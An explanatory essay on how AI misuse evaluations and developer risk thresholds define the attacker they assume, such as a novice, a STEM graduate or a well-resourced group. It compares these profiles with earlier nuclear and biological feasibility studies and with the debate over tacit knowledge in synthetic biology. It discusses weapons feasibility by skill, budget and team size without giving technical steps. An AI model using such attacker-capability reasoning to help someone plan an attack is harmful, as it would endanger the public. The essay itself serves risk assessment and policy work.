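# The attackers assumed in AI misuse studies and risk thresholds

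## What an assumed attacker is and where it enters a risk assessment

AI developers and government institutes test whether AI systems could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Because they cannot run these tests on real terrorists, they use an attacker archetype, a simplified profile of the person or group they expect to misuse the system, such as a "novice", someone with a science degree, an "expert" or a "well-resourced group". The choice of archetype can reverse a finding. A system that is good at working out why an experiment failed might save a trained team with a laboratory a year of work, but it is close to harmless in the hands of a beginner with a month to spare and no laboratory, who never gets as far as a failed experiment. A system that teaches undergraduate technique well would help the beginner a great deal but not the team, which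 already knows the material.

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI misuse in terms of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials and people available to that actor. Few actors start at the bottom, and a state or criminal organisation already has many rungs. An AI system adds more. Whether the added rungs reach the gate depends on how many the actor already had, so the same system can create very different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert, an equipped organisation or a state programme.

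### Uplift, baselines and thresholds

The usual word for what the AI system adds is uplift: how much better a person does with the system than with the other resources available. Those other resources, typically internet search and published literature, are the baseline. For an attacker *a* attempting a task *t*, the definition comes to this:

uplift(*a*, *t*) = P(success | *a*, *t*, baseline plus AI) − P(success | *a*, *t*, baseline alone)

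The attacker appears in both terms, so a model's uplift is, strictly, always for a particular attacker and task. The task matters too, as two results presented together by CSIS illustrate. Non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone, but a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

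Researchers do not all use the word "uplift" in the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the conflicts. RAND, a US research organisation, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute reserved it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it mainly for CBRN risks and does not define a method. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human and therefore no attacker.

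An uplift trial is an experiment that estimates the quantity above by comparing people who have an AI system with similar people who do not. Its designers must choose a baseline, which can be the tools available now or those available in some fixed year. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, Anthropic was then using the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI the tools of 2021. If designers compare each new model with tools that include last year's models, every increase can look small while the total help available keeps growing. A fixed year guards against this, but the comparison becomes less and less like the world in which an attacker would act. The Forum leaves the choice open. A baseline also helps some people more than others. For example, a search engine is more useful to someone who already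 knows what to search for.

Trial results inform a developer's decisions through its safety framework, a published policy on severe risks. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer has promised to add safeguards or reassess. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, bars deployment of a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks, and requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical". A developer can also set a limit on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure and involves no attacker, or on the estimated probability and severity of harm, which matter most but are very hard to measure reliably. Capability thresholds fall between these two in both ease of measurement and relevance to harm, and the Frontier Model Forum found them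 to be the most common choice for biology. Setting one requires assuming an attacker, because an ability is dangerous only if someone uses it.

Many thresholds also distinguish a known threat, meaning a weapon or pathogen that already exists, from a novel threat, which would be new.

### Three places where an attacker enters

The assumed attacker is most visible in the wording of a threshold. Amazon's threshold, for example, covers a model that would let "a non-subject matter expert" reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Such phrases leave much to interpretation. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies and was left asking what makes someone an expert, what counts as well-resourced, and where low skill ends and medium skill begins. Some of the policies name only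 the harm and describe no attacker.

Anyone who runs a trial has to answer such questions, because the choice of participants is an assumption about the attacker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon researchers and their collaborators, defined "non-subject matter expert" by setting minimum and maximum levels of education for each type of weapon. For the chemical part of the study, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have completed a major or minor in the field. The biological and radiological parts had similar rules. The nuclear part had no minimum, on the reasoning that introductory courses teach little about weapons and that the main danger is the smuggling of material, for which there is no curriculum. More than 2,000 people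 registered, and 527 ended up in the study. They wrote plans for specialists to grade but did not carry them out.

Gupta and colleagues defend both limits. They argue that people below the floor could not act on a model's instructions, and that people above the ceiling already have the knowledge, so including them would inflate the measured effect. They add that safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model *newly* enables someone. The inflation argument is weak for a trial with a control group, since the experts' existing skill would show up in both arms and cancel out. The argument from safety frameworks is stronger, but it reflects a decision about which attacker to worry about, which the trial's results cannot confirm. The study found material uplift only for radiological scenarios, in a model that Amazon then modified and retested. That finding applies to people who have taken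 a course or two, and it leaves open how much the same model would have helped a doctoral chemist.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that a truly representative participant population is "probably impossible" to recruit. It predicts that most studies of this kind will rely on college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI.

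The last place an assumed attacker enters a risk assessment is the population that a risk model counts. A risk model turns evidence about capability into an estimate of expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with an estimate of the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then uses experts' judgments of how far particular test results should move each factor in that estimate. Someone has to decide how many potential attackers there are and of what kind. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which covers individuals and very small groups who might start an epidemic, uses a population of about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others.

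Which group of potential attackers gains the most uplift from an AI system depends on how the gain is counted. Righetti considers a hypothetical system that could coach people through both laboratory work and planning, and assumes that it would raise the share able to make a virus in a laboratory from 20 to 40 per cent of the PhDs, from 1 to 11 per cent of the STEM graduates and from 0.1 to 1 per cent of everyone else. The PhDs gain most in percentage points, but the graduates gain most as a ratio, with an elevenfold rise against a doubling for the PhDs. The graduates also gain most in headcount, because the groups differ in size. The system would newly enable about 2 million graduates, 1.8 million others and only 30,000 PhDs. These figures rest on one author's assumptions, and headcount alone doesn't measure risk, which also depends on how many of these people would ever try, a factor the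 model includes in a later step.

The assumed attacker can differ between the three places. Someone with a biology degree belongs to the group that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes as having "basic technical backgrounds", and also to Righetti's 20 million, but would have been too qualified for the biological part of Amazon's trial. An analyst who wanted to apply a result from that trial to either of the other two documents would have to guess how much difference a degree makes.

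### What a full description would fix

A label such as "novice" mostly describes an attacker's schooling, which is a poor guide even to skill. Much laboratory ability is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing or from a mentor and find hard to write down, and two people with the same degree may differ widely in it. A fuller description would state the attacker's general skill, specialist knowledge, money, time, helpers, access to facilities and materials, and intent. Musheno's ladder is a little misleading because it ranks attackers on a single scale, while more of one of these things cannot always make up for a lack of another. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment does not help someone who has no centrifuges.

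The table compares Amazon's threshold with the attacker in the trial that its researchers ran, and with the least capable tier in Righetti's classification.

| | Amazon's threshold | Gupta and colleagues: chemical, biological and radiological scenarios | Righetti: "non-expert individual(s)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill and specialist knowledge | Not a subject-matter expert | At least one relevant college course; no finished major or minor in the field | No more than an undergraduate degree |
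| Money | Not stated | $7,500 | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Not stated | Six hours to write a plan, with four more for those who revised it | Not stated |
| Helpers | Not stated | A lone actor | One to five people in all |
| Facilities and materials | Not stated | Left to the plan, within the budget | A basic set-up at home |
| Intent | Not stated | A written life history and motive | Estimated separately, as the share who would try in a given year |

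In the money row, the richest of Righetti's "non-experts" has more than a hundred times the budget of Amazon's. Time is harder for trials to deal with. Gupta and colleagues told their graders that a real adversary might have weeks or months to prepare, and asked them not to mark a plan down for being brief if it covered the necessary steps. That is a sensible way to correct for terse writing, but it cannot show what a participant would have learned from the model by the third week.

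Even tests without human participants involve assumptions about an attacker's time and money. Zhang asks whether an evaluator should credit a model with a task if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred. If a single attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent, over five attempts, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, over a hundred. An attacker with the time and money for many attempts gets closer to the 87 per cent, provided that they can recognise a good answer among the bad ones, which a novice often cannot do. The right number of attempts therefore depends on the attacker's knowledge as well as their time, and a score reported without specifying the attacker rests on unstated assumptions about both.

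Trials handle intent less well than any other attribute of an attacker. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a page about the person they were to imagine being, which may help with perspective but cannot give a student the desire to kill. Sandbrink (2023) pointed out early, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, that more people may attempt a laboratory feat if AI makes it look more achievable. The system would then increase the number of attempts as well as the chance that each succeeds. An experiment that recruits its participants and assigns them a task cannot detect this increase in attempts.

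Some descriptions specify more than the attacker's education. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to spend. When a description covers only education, the evaluator fills in the missing attributes, often without writing them down, so two teams can test different attackers under the same label.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

The terms "novice" and "expert" reflect two separate worries about AI. It might enable more people to do what only a few can do already, and it might enable the most capable people to do what nobody could do before. Sandbrink drew this distinction early and tied it to two kinds of software. Chatbots built on large language models would mainly widen access by explaining existing knowledge to people who lacked it. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and propose new proteins or organisms, would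 mainly increase the maximum harm that someone could cause. If the two were combined, more people would be able to cause that greater harm.

Thresholds follow this division fairly closely. Those for novices usually concern known threats, and those for experts usually concern novel ones. Anthropic's current policy, for example, pairs people of basic technical background with existing weapons and a well-resourced team with new ones. This pairing is a convention that leaves gaps. A trained biologist might use AI to produce a known pathogen more quickly or reliably, which neither widens access much nor raises the ceiling. In May 2025, Microsoft's framework covered experts and known threats at its "medium" level, below the levels for less skilled people. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry had by then fully agreed only on the need to measure uplift for low-skilled actors.

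Since 2023, the two worries have become less closely tied to separate types of software. Sandbrink expected that language models trained further on biological data might become the most powerful design tools, and Anthropic now applies both of its thresholds to AI systems in general. A single model can raise both worries, but the evidence for one does not carry over to the other. Researchers can study access by recruiting ordinary people and counting how many succeed. To study the ceiling, they would need to know what a strong team could achieve that no team has achieved before, which leaves them with few suitable participants and no past successes to compare against. A trial in which novices gain nothing is informative about access but provides almost no evidence about the ceiling. Righetti applies the same distinction to his own estimate, which concerns the spread of known skills among people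 with few resources. He therefore suggests reading it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from systems of that ability.

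## Government assessments and trial builds before AI

The worry that rare and dangerous skills would spread is much older than AI. In the early 1960s, the concern was that more countries would build nuclear weapons. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, US analysts began to speak of the "Nth country problem", since nobody knew how many others would follow (National Security Archive, 2025). President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The number depended largely on how hard it was to design a bomb without access to secrets, which one US weapons laboratory tried to determine.

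### Three physicists and an imaginary country

The Nth Country Experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967 at the laboratory in Livermore, California. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce using only unclassified information.

The first two participants, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had recently finished PhDs in physics. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They worked part-time, and a job planned for one year took three. They could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid anything classified. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing, because managers feared that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised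 expressions" would give answers away.

The attacker Livermore had in mind was a government, although people remember the three physicists who designed the weapon. The rules called for a weapon that would give a small nation significant influence in foreign affairs. The physicists could assume that their imaginary country had the factories and workshops to build what they designed. An appendix to the final report estimated that the plants for producing the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including pay for several hundred people.

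The three were also stronger than typical new PhDs. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and these three ranked in the top quarter of US physics PhDs. They chose the harder of two basic designs, partly because they found it a more appealing problem, though they admitted they could have finished the other much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers thought this was a logical choice for a scientist but noted that a government might care more about quick results.

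The physicists declared their final design credible without a test. Whether it would have worked is still unclear, because government censors cut the conclusions and most of the technical discussion from the released report. In the surviving fragments, the reviewers say that two of the physicists' numbers disagreed with their own calculations, which used computer codes the physicists did not have. They also thought that confidence in the predicted explosive force was unwarranted. On this basis, Wellerstein (2012) argued in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that nobody should cite the experiment as evidence that bombs are easy to design. At the time, the best evidence that the design would have worked was Dobson's memory of Frank saying that the device would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Further evidence comes from the National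 Security Archive's documents, which include a State Department notice describing the design as "workable" and Frank's statement to officials that the experiment had been a success. Livermore seems to have had more faith in the result than Wellerstein supposed, though its reasons remain secret.

A sound design would still have left most of the work undone. Both men already had doctorates and neither built anything, although *The Guardian* headlined its 2003 account "How Two Students Built an A-Bomb". They did not have to produce the nuclear material, make the parts or assemble them safely. Wellerstein adds that American and Soviet designers owed their confidence to thousands of test explosions. Frank told audiences that understanding is much harder to pass on than a set of blueprints, an early form of the argument about tacit knowledge.

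Livermore's experiment was equivalent to an uplift trial with a single team in the baseline arm and no other arm to compare it with. One success, if it was a success, shows what three unusually able people could do in three years, but not how often such teams would fail. Amazon's trial was far larger but, like Livermore's, stopped at the written plan.

### How many specialists a small group needs

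By the mid-1970s, the assumed builder was a small group rather than a country. Theodore Taylor, a former bomb designer, helped raise the alarm about nuclear terrorism in 1974 by arguing that terrorists could do terrible damage with an explosion too weak to interest an army. The rules of Livermore's experiment had required a "militarily significant" explosion. Wellerstein therefore considers the experiment nearly useless as evidence about terrorists, who would have no reason to attempt such an elaborate design. Lowering the standard of success also lowers the skill an attacker needs, so a claim about who could build a weapon means little without a standard for how well the weapon must work.

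In 1977, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on scientific questions, judged that a few people with no access to classified literature "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device" if they had the nuclear material and "a fraction of a million dollars", as quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Report points to threat of nuclear-plant raids*. The group would have to include someone able to search and understand the technical literature in several fields, and "a jack-of-all-trades technician". OTA warned that the device might fail completely because of bad design or workmanship. A state could get much better odds of success within about two years, using perhaps a dozen well-trained people and a few tens of millions of dollars.

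Ten years later, Mark, Taylor and three colleagues (1987) gave a more demanding account in *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* They thought that the number of specialists "could scarcely be fewer than three or four" and might well have to be higher. OTA had listed people whom the group must include but set no upper limit, so the two accounts disagree less about the number of people than about the kind. OTA's literature searcher is a generalist who can learn from print, while the 1987 team is chosen for knowledge and experience that its members already have.

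Mark, Taylor and colleagues also required the specialists to be willing, though they allowed that money or coercion might play a part. This requirement makes larger teams much harder to recruit. If an organiser had a one-in-ten chance of recruiting each specialist, independently of the others, they would fill a team of two once in 100 attempts, but a team of four only once in 10,000. Experience of violence would not help much with the technical work, since the 1987 paper describes the necessary attributes as quite distinct from the paramilitary skills that people usually associate with terrorists.

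In *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of its 1977 report, OTA considered the motives of adversaries including profit-minded criminals, political extremists, dissident factions within a government, violent opponents of nuclear power and disgruntled employees of the nuclear industry. No terrorist incident in the previous 50 years had killed more than 150 people, although terrorists had had the means to kill many more. OTA reasoned that mass murder might drive away sympathisers and bring on a crackdown, and that a plot to commit it might divide the group and lead someone to betray it. OTA did not rely on this restraint, because a desperate or nihilistic group might not share it, and the attacks of September 2001 showed that its caution was justified.

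### A small plant in the Nevada desert

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency went a step beyond Livermore by building a small biological production plant. Starting in late 1999, its Project BACUS converted an old recreation hall and barbershop on the former nuclear test site in Nevada. Lowy (2001), in *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax*, put the cost at about $1.6 million. Despite that headline, the team grew only harmless bacteria as a stand-in for anthrax. The team's microbiologists and engineers had experience common in the pharmaceutical or pesticide industry, and none was an expert in germ warfare. They used ordinary commercial equipment and were producing significant quantities within weeks.

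Officials described the purpose in different ways. In AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001), they said they had wanted to see how difficult and costly such a plant would be, and then whether it gave off "signatures" that outsiders could detect. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) of 4 September, the day the project became public, the Pentagon's spokeswoman mentioned only the signatures. Pentagon officials also told Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, that the project showed how easily "a terrorist or rogue nation" could build such a plant, a phrase that groups a handful of people with a national government. Jay Davis, the former head of the agency, went further, telling Lowy that a terrorist "could easily" grow the real thing in a facility like this.

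The project supports a much narrower claim. Its builders were professionals with a seven-figure budget and the government's permission, and they risked neither arrest nor infection. They did not have to obtain a dangerous strain. They stopped before the product became a weapon, because officials did not want to violate the treaty banning biological weapons, and they did not try to develop a way to spread it, which Davis considered the real question. BACUS is decent evidence that people with industrial training can manage one stage of the work without any background in weapons, but it shows very little about amateurs. The agency would have learned more about them by giving the same money to people without technical training.

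In *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), Tucker warned of "mirror-imaging", the belief that an adversary would approach a technical problem as the analyst does. Tucker was criticising laboratory studies of hypothetical future pathogens, but the risk is at least as great when the analyst plays the adversary. The Livermore physicists, for example, preferred the more interesting bomb.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had taken a less alarming view in September 1999, shortly before the Nevada plant was built. It considered terrorists without state help who wanted to cause at least 1,000 deaths or illnesses. Hinton (1999), in *Combating Terrorism*, told a congressional subcommittee that in most cases they would face significant technical and operational obstacles. They would need specialised knowledge to make and deliver nearly all biological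 agents and most chemical ones, the main exception being toxic chemicals already used in industry. Biological agents required expertise in many scientific disciplines, which suggests a team more than a gifted individual. In the report behind the testimony, *Combating Terrorism* (1999), GAO called the challenges of causing mass casualties with a biological weapon "extraordinary" for anyone working outside a state-run laboratory.

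The GAO and Pentagon findings conflict less than they appear to. The main biological difficulties that GAO identified come before and after the stage that the BACUS team completed. GAO's conclusion also depends on the figure of 1,000 casualties, and someone who wanted to harm ten people would face fewer obstacles. GAO's advisers included veterans of American and foreign weapons programmes. They know where projects fail, but they may judge a weapon by military standards and so overestimate the difficulty for an attacker who would settle for less.

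GAO also complained that the government was paying for defences without having decided which attackers they were meant to stop. Intelligence agencies had estimated the threat from foreign terrorists, but nobody had produced a comparable estimate for domestic terrorists. The FBI ranked broad categories of agent using its case records, which included hoaxes. Meanwhile, the health department was stockpiling medicines based on what seemed to GAO to be worst-case assumptions. The FBI agreed to prepare the missing estimate of the domestic threat.

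### Writing the attacker down

Nuclear regulators dealt with a similar gap in the 1970s by describing an attacker in some detail. Before 1976 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not defined the attack that its licensed sites had to withstand. For a review of 15 sites holding weapons-usable material, it defined one attack by a single employee, in any position, and another by three well-trained outsiders with legally obtainable weapons, possibly helped by one insider. The reviewers judged 8 of the 15 sites able to withstand both, as OTA reported in *The Non-State Adversary*. The NRC then told the sites to prepare for a worse attack, in which two or more insiders conspired with several outsiders carrying automatic rifles and explosives.

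Regulators call this kind of specification a design basis threat. It states the attackers' number, equipment and inside help, and the operator of a site must be able to stop them. Reviewers can check a site against these details, which they could not do with a word such as "terrorist", so two reviewers inspecting the same site might reach the same verdict. When the NRC added a second insider, operators could see exactly how the standard had changed.

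The NRC did not need to show that such an attack was likely, because a design basis threat sets out which attackers a site must be able to stop without estimating how often they will come. US agencies recorded 288 threats or violent incidents against nuclear-related sites and offices between 1969 and 1975, of which 240 were bomb threats, and OTA considered every nuclear incident up to then to be low-level. The design basis threat covers the theft of material but not the skill needed to use it. An AI developer would have to specify attackers' training, money and time instead of their weapons, but could be just as specific.

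### What remains in today's labels

Whether or not AI developers had these assessments in mind, the "STEM graduate" is much like Livermore's physicists, who had scientific schooling but no weapons experience and no access to secrets. The open literature they relied on is now part of the baseline. However, the required schooling has fallen from a carefully selected researcher's doctorate to a bachelor's degree, and the graduate has to do everything alone at home, without the imaginary country's workshops and several hundred employees.

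OTA's small group is probably a closer match. A language model could plausibly replace the group member who can search and understand the literature in several fields, but it is a much weaker replacement for the technician. How dangerous a model makes the graduate depends largely on whether the graduate can do both jobs with its help.

The "well-resourced group" resembles OTA's state programme and, at the smaller end, the team that Mark, Taylor and colleagues described. Selden used almost the same words after September 2001, when he said that terrorists could build a nuclear weapon if they were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". OTA specified a dozen specialists, tens of millions of dollars and about two years, but the modern label has no numbers, so it could describe either that programme or a team with the $1.6 million spent on BACUS. Neither modern label covers inside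 help, which the NRC included in its 1976 specification, or the difficulty of finding willing specialists.

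## The dispute over amateurs and experts in synthetic biology

The team that built the Pentagon's plant in Nevada grew harmless bacteria, so it never had to obtain a dangerous strain. A real attacker would have had to steal one, find one in nature or get one from a laboratory. Synthetic biology, a field that emerged at the start of this century, aims to make biology easier to engineer. It added another way to obtain a pathogen, because scientists learned to construct some viruses from a published genetic sequence. Governments began to worry that people outside professional laboratories would soon be able to do the same.

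### Three viruses and the people who made them

In 2002, Cello, Paul and Wimmer at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made poliovirus from its published sequence, without using any natural virus. In 2005, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reconstructed the influenza virus that killed around 50 million people in the 1918 pandemic, using genetic material from preserved lung tissue. In March 2017, the American company Tonix announced that a Canadian scientist had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for a project to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Noyce, Lederman and Evans published the work in 2018. The horsepox genome is more than 25 times as long as that of poliovirus.

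Many commentators took these achievements as a sign of what less skilled people would soon be able to do. *Principles of synthetic biology*, which describes the first two, says that "gene and genome synthesis is becoming available to all". Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, collected many such statements. Maurer and Zoloth, for instance, wrote in 2007 that synthetic biologists had already shown how terrorists could obtain organisms that existed only in guarded facilities. China's delegation to the treaty banning biological weapons said that even some individuals could now make smallpox. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) called the synthesis "an important Rubicon" that brought the world a step closer to the return of smallpox.

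Professional scientists did the work in all three cases. Jefferson and colleagues point out that the polio and influenza projects needed specialist expertise, experience and equipment that an amateur at home could not easily get. The closest to an amateur was a *Guardian* journalist who ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA to a residential address. This showed that somebody without training could make a purchase, the first step in a long process, though the journalist thought it showed how easily terrorists could obtain "the basic ingredients of biological weapons".

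A first synthesis helps those who attempt it later by showing that it can be done, and a published method spares them some false starts. But other specialists are best placed to use that help. One objection to publishing the horsepox work was that it would be useful to a scientific group determined to make smallpox. That concern is serious, but it is separate from the concern about hobbyists.

### The case that skill was spreading

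Some of the earliest warnings came from promoters of synthetic biology. Drew Endy, one of the field's founders, wrote of "the probable inability to control the distribution" of the technologies needed to manipulate living systems. Rob Carlson opened a 2003 article by predicting that the home molecular laboratory was not far off. In 2008 Markus Schmidt, who had led a European project on the field's social and ethical issues, asked readers to imagine a world where "practically anybody with an average IQ" could create new organisms in a garage.

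These predictions rested on synthetic biologists' hope of building a catalogue of standard biological parts that would behave as described wherever anyone used them. A designer could then combine parts without the years of practice that biologists had needed to make each one work. In 2009, Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and a co-author called the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" in bioengineering, and therefore on an important barrier to biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker, whose 2004 paper had warned analysts against assuming that an adversary would think as they did, expected the tools to end up in commercial kits. He thought that as college and perhaps high-school students learned to use them, a "hacker culture" might emerge and increase the risk of reckless or malevolent experiments.

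The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which has advised the US government since 2005, also expected the field to widen to include "students at all levels, including high school" and hobbyists with no link to a research institution. The board said it was concerned that these newcomers might not have absorbed the ethical norms of professional biology, a concern about carelessness as much as terrorism.

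The World Health Organization (WHO) was concerned specifically with smallpox. Two laboratories hold the last known stocks of the virus, and member states have argued for years about when to destroy them. Destruction achieves less if somebody could make the virus again. At the member states' request, WHO convened an independent group on synthetic biology and smallpox, which met in Geneva in June 2015, and summarised its conclusions for them in *Smallpox eradication* (2016). In a report for the 2019 World Health Assembly, WHO stated that the new technologies made it possible to create the virus "using publicly available information and common laboratory procedures". The phrase describes the information and the procedures without specifying who could use them. Procedures that are common among virologists can still be too difficult for almost everyone else.

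American politicians described the likely attacker but disagreed about how much training an attack would require. Bill Frist, then the Senate majority leader, spoke of "a few technicians of middling skill" with a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told members of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2011 that a crude but effective weapon required "college-level chemistry and biology". That same year, two former senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent, wrote of a small team with graduate training in several key disciplines. Testing these warnings would have meant recruiting technicians for the first, undergraduates for the second and several people with higher degrees for the third. Politicians nevertheless used all three to argue that biological weapons were coming within reach of terrorists.

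### What written instructions leave out

Critics of this view relied on the idea of tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summarized as "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished several kinds, and Revill and Jefferson applied his classification to biological weapons and synthetic biology. Weak tacit knowledge is what an expert could write down but has not, for lack of time, willingness or awareness. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a feel for handling very small volumes of liquid, which a learner acquires by practice. Collective or communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members have different specialities and have learned to work together, so no single member could pass it on.

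The distinction matters for any technology that supplies information. Better documentation can, in principle, turn weak tacit knowledge into ordinary text. It can tell people which manual skills to practise but cannot give them those skills, and it does even less to replace a team.

Kathleen Vogel interviewed the researchers behind the poliovirus experiment to look for tacit knowledge in their work. She found that one of the hardest steps depended on craft-like technique, specific to people and place, and that the published protocols didn't indicate how difficult it was. A reader who followed the paper faithfully might therefore fail without knowing why. This is good evidence that a published method can leave out something essential, but it comes from a single experiment and doesn't show how long a competent outsider would need to work out the missing part.

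Jefferson and colleagues added evidence about beginners from studies of student teams in iGEM, an annual competition in which undergraduates design and build biological systems. The teams received considerable guidance from senior academics, and the students trained in biology tended to do the laboratory work. One student who had planned to combine modelling with experiments gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics and apply them. An observer of two other teams reported many cycles of failed experiments, partly because the supposedly standard parts did not work reliably. Amateurs at a Manchester community laboratory found even measuring out small volumes of liquid "a bit of an art", and the more experienced among them said it had taken weeks to learn.

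Even if standardisation succeeds, engineering biology may still require skill. At a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held in London in 2014, participants compared synthetic biology with aircraft manufacture, where the parts are well understood but an ordinary member of the public still cannot build a plane and run an airline. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that *anybody* will be able to engineer biology, but a weaker reply to the claim that more people will, since amateurs do build and fly light aircraft from kits. How reassuring it is depends on whether an attacker needs to make something as difficult as an airliner or only as difficult as a kit plane.

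The same workshop showed that the field's promoters were in an awkward position. If synthetic biology still depended on craft skill, it was less dangerous than its critics feared but had also achieved less of its engineering ambition. If it no longer did, both its promise and its danger were greater. A companion paper, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, describes de-skilling as something that synthetic biologists advocated and governments feared. Both groups therefore had reasons to describe that future as if it had nearly arrived, synthetic biologists to attract funding and governments to justify precautions. Jefferson and colleagues objected to policy that treated speculation about garage biology as a description of the present, though they did not claim that there was no threat.

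### How far the history of state programmes reaches

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley provides the longest historical record in support of the sceptical case. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* studies the failures of weapons programmes, including well-resourced national ones. She later applied the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, where she says that every innovation since the 1980s has prompted the same prediction that weapons would become easier to make, and that lack of access to technology seldom held programmes back. Her leading example is a Soviet factory that took five years to produce an anthrax weapon designed elsewhere, even though it had detailed protocols and samples. The factory made progress only after the designers came to work alongside its staff.

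Even a superpower's factory could not work from instructions, but we can conclude the same of a beginner with a chatbot only if both are attempting the same thing. The Soviet factory had to adapt a process to a new site and run it on an industrial scale, and much of the sceptics' evidence concerns such problems of production, storage and delivery. Someone who wanted to cause a small outbreak would face fewer of them. A contagious virus further complicates the comparison because it can spread between people after a small release. The historical record is a better guide to large attacks with non-contagious weapons than to attacks that rely on contagion.

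Small groups have fewer handovers between sites than states do, so they would suffer less from the failure that held up the Soviet factory, but they also have fewer specialists, less money and no designers to send for. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that secrecy in covert programmes tends to hinder learning by limiting who may talk to whom. This seems likely to apply to terrorists at least as much as to governments. The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which failed with biological agents despite ample equipment.

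Her argument about AI, which does not depend on scale, is that users without relevant knowledge cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and that even correct instructions need adjusting to local equipment and conditions. AI might therefore help experts to diagnose problems while leaving beginners stuck. This prediction is plausible, but weapons programmes that ended before chatbots existed cannot confirm it. Laboratory trials of novices using AI test it more directly. The historical argument also risks circular reasoning, because an analyst can, after the event, attribute almost any failure despite good instructions to missing tacit knowledge. The argument is useful in a forecast only if analysts specify in advance which skills a task requires and how long people take to learn them.

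### A reply from laboratory scientists

In October 2026, scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ranked skills by how long they take to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues accept the established classification of tacit knowledge, but argue that it explains why knowledge is hard to articulate, while a risk assessment needs to know how hard it is to acquire. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without, and that learning to run a protocol in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. They put learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions at months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented at years.

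The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. The Manchester amateurs took weeks to learn to handle small volumes, which matches SecureBio's estimate for unsupervised learners almost exactly. Jia and colleagues also accept that expert judgment is a real barrier and that acquiring it often requires years of practice and access to mentors. They object that people use one term for both judgment and manual skill, so the difficulty of acquiring judgment makes manual skill look harder to learn than it is.

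SecureBio's scientists argue that basic skills are within reach by citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home, and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM each year. Most of these people had teachers, laboratories and time, so the examples show that ordinary students can learn the techniques under ordinary instruction. They are weaker evidence about a person who must learn alone and in secret. Both sides cite iGEM, and both of their descriptions of it can be true. Jefferson and colleagues saw beginners who depended on guidance and divided the work according to prior training, while SecureBio's scientists see thousands of young people becoming competent.

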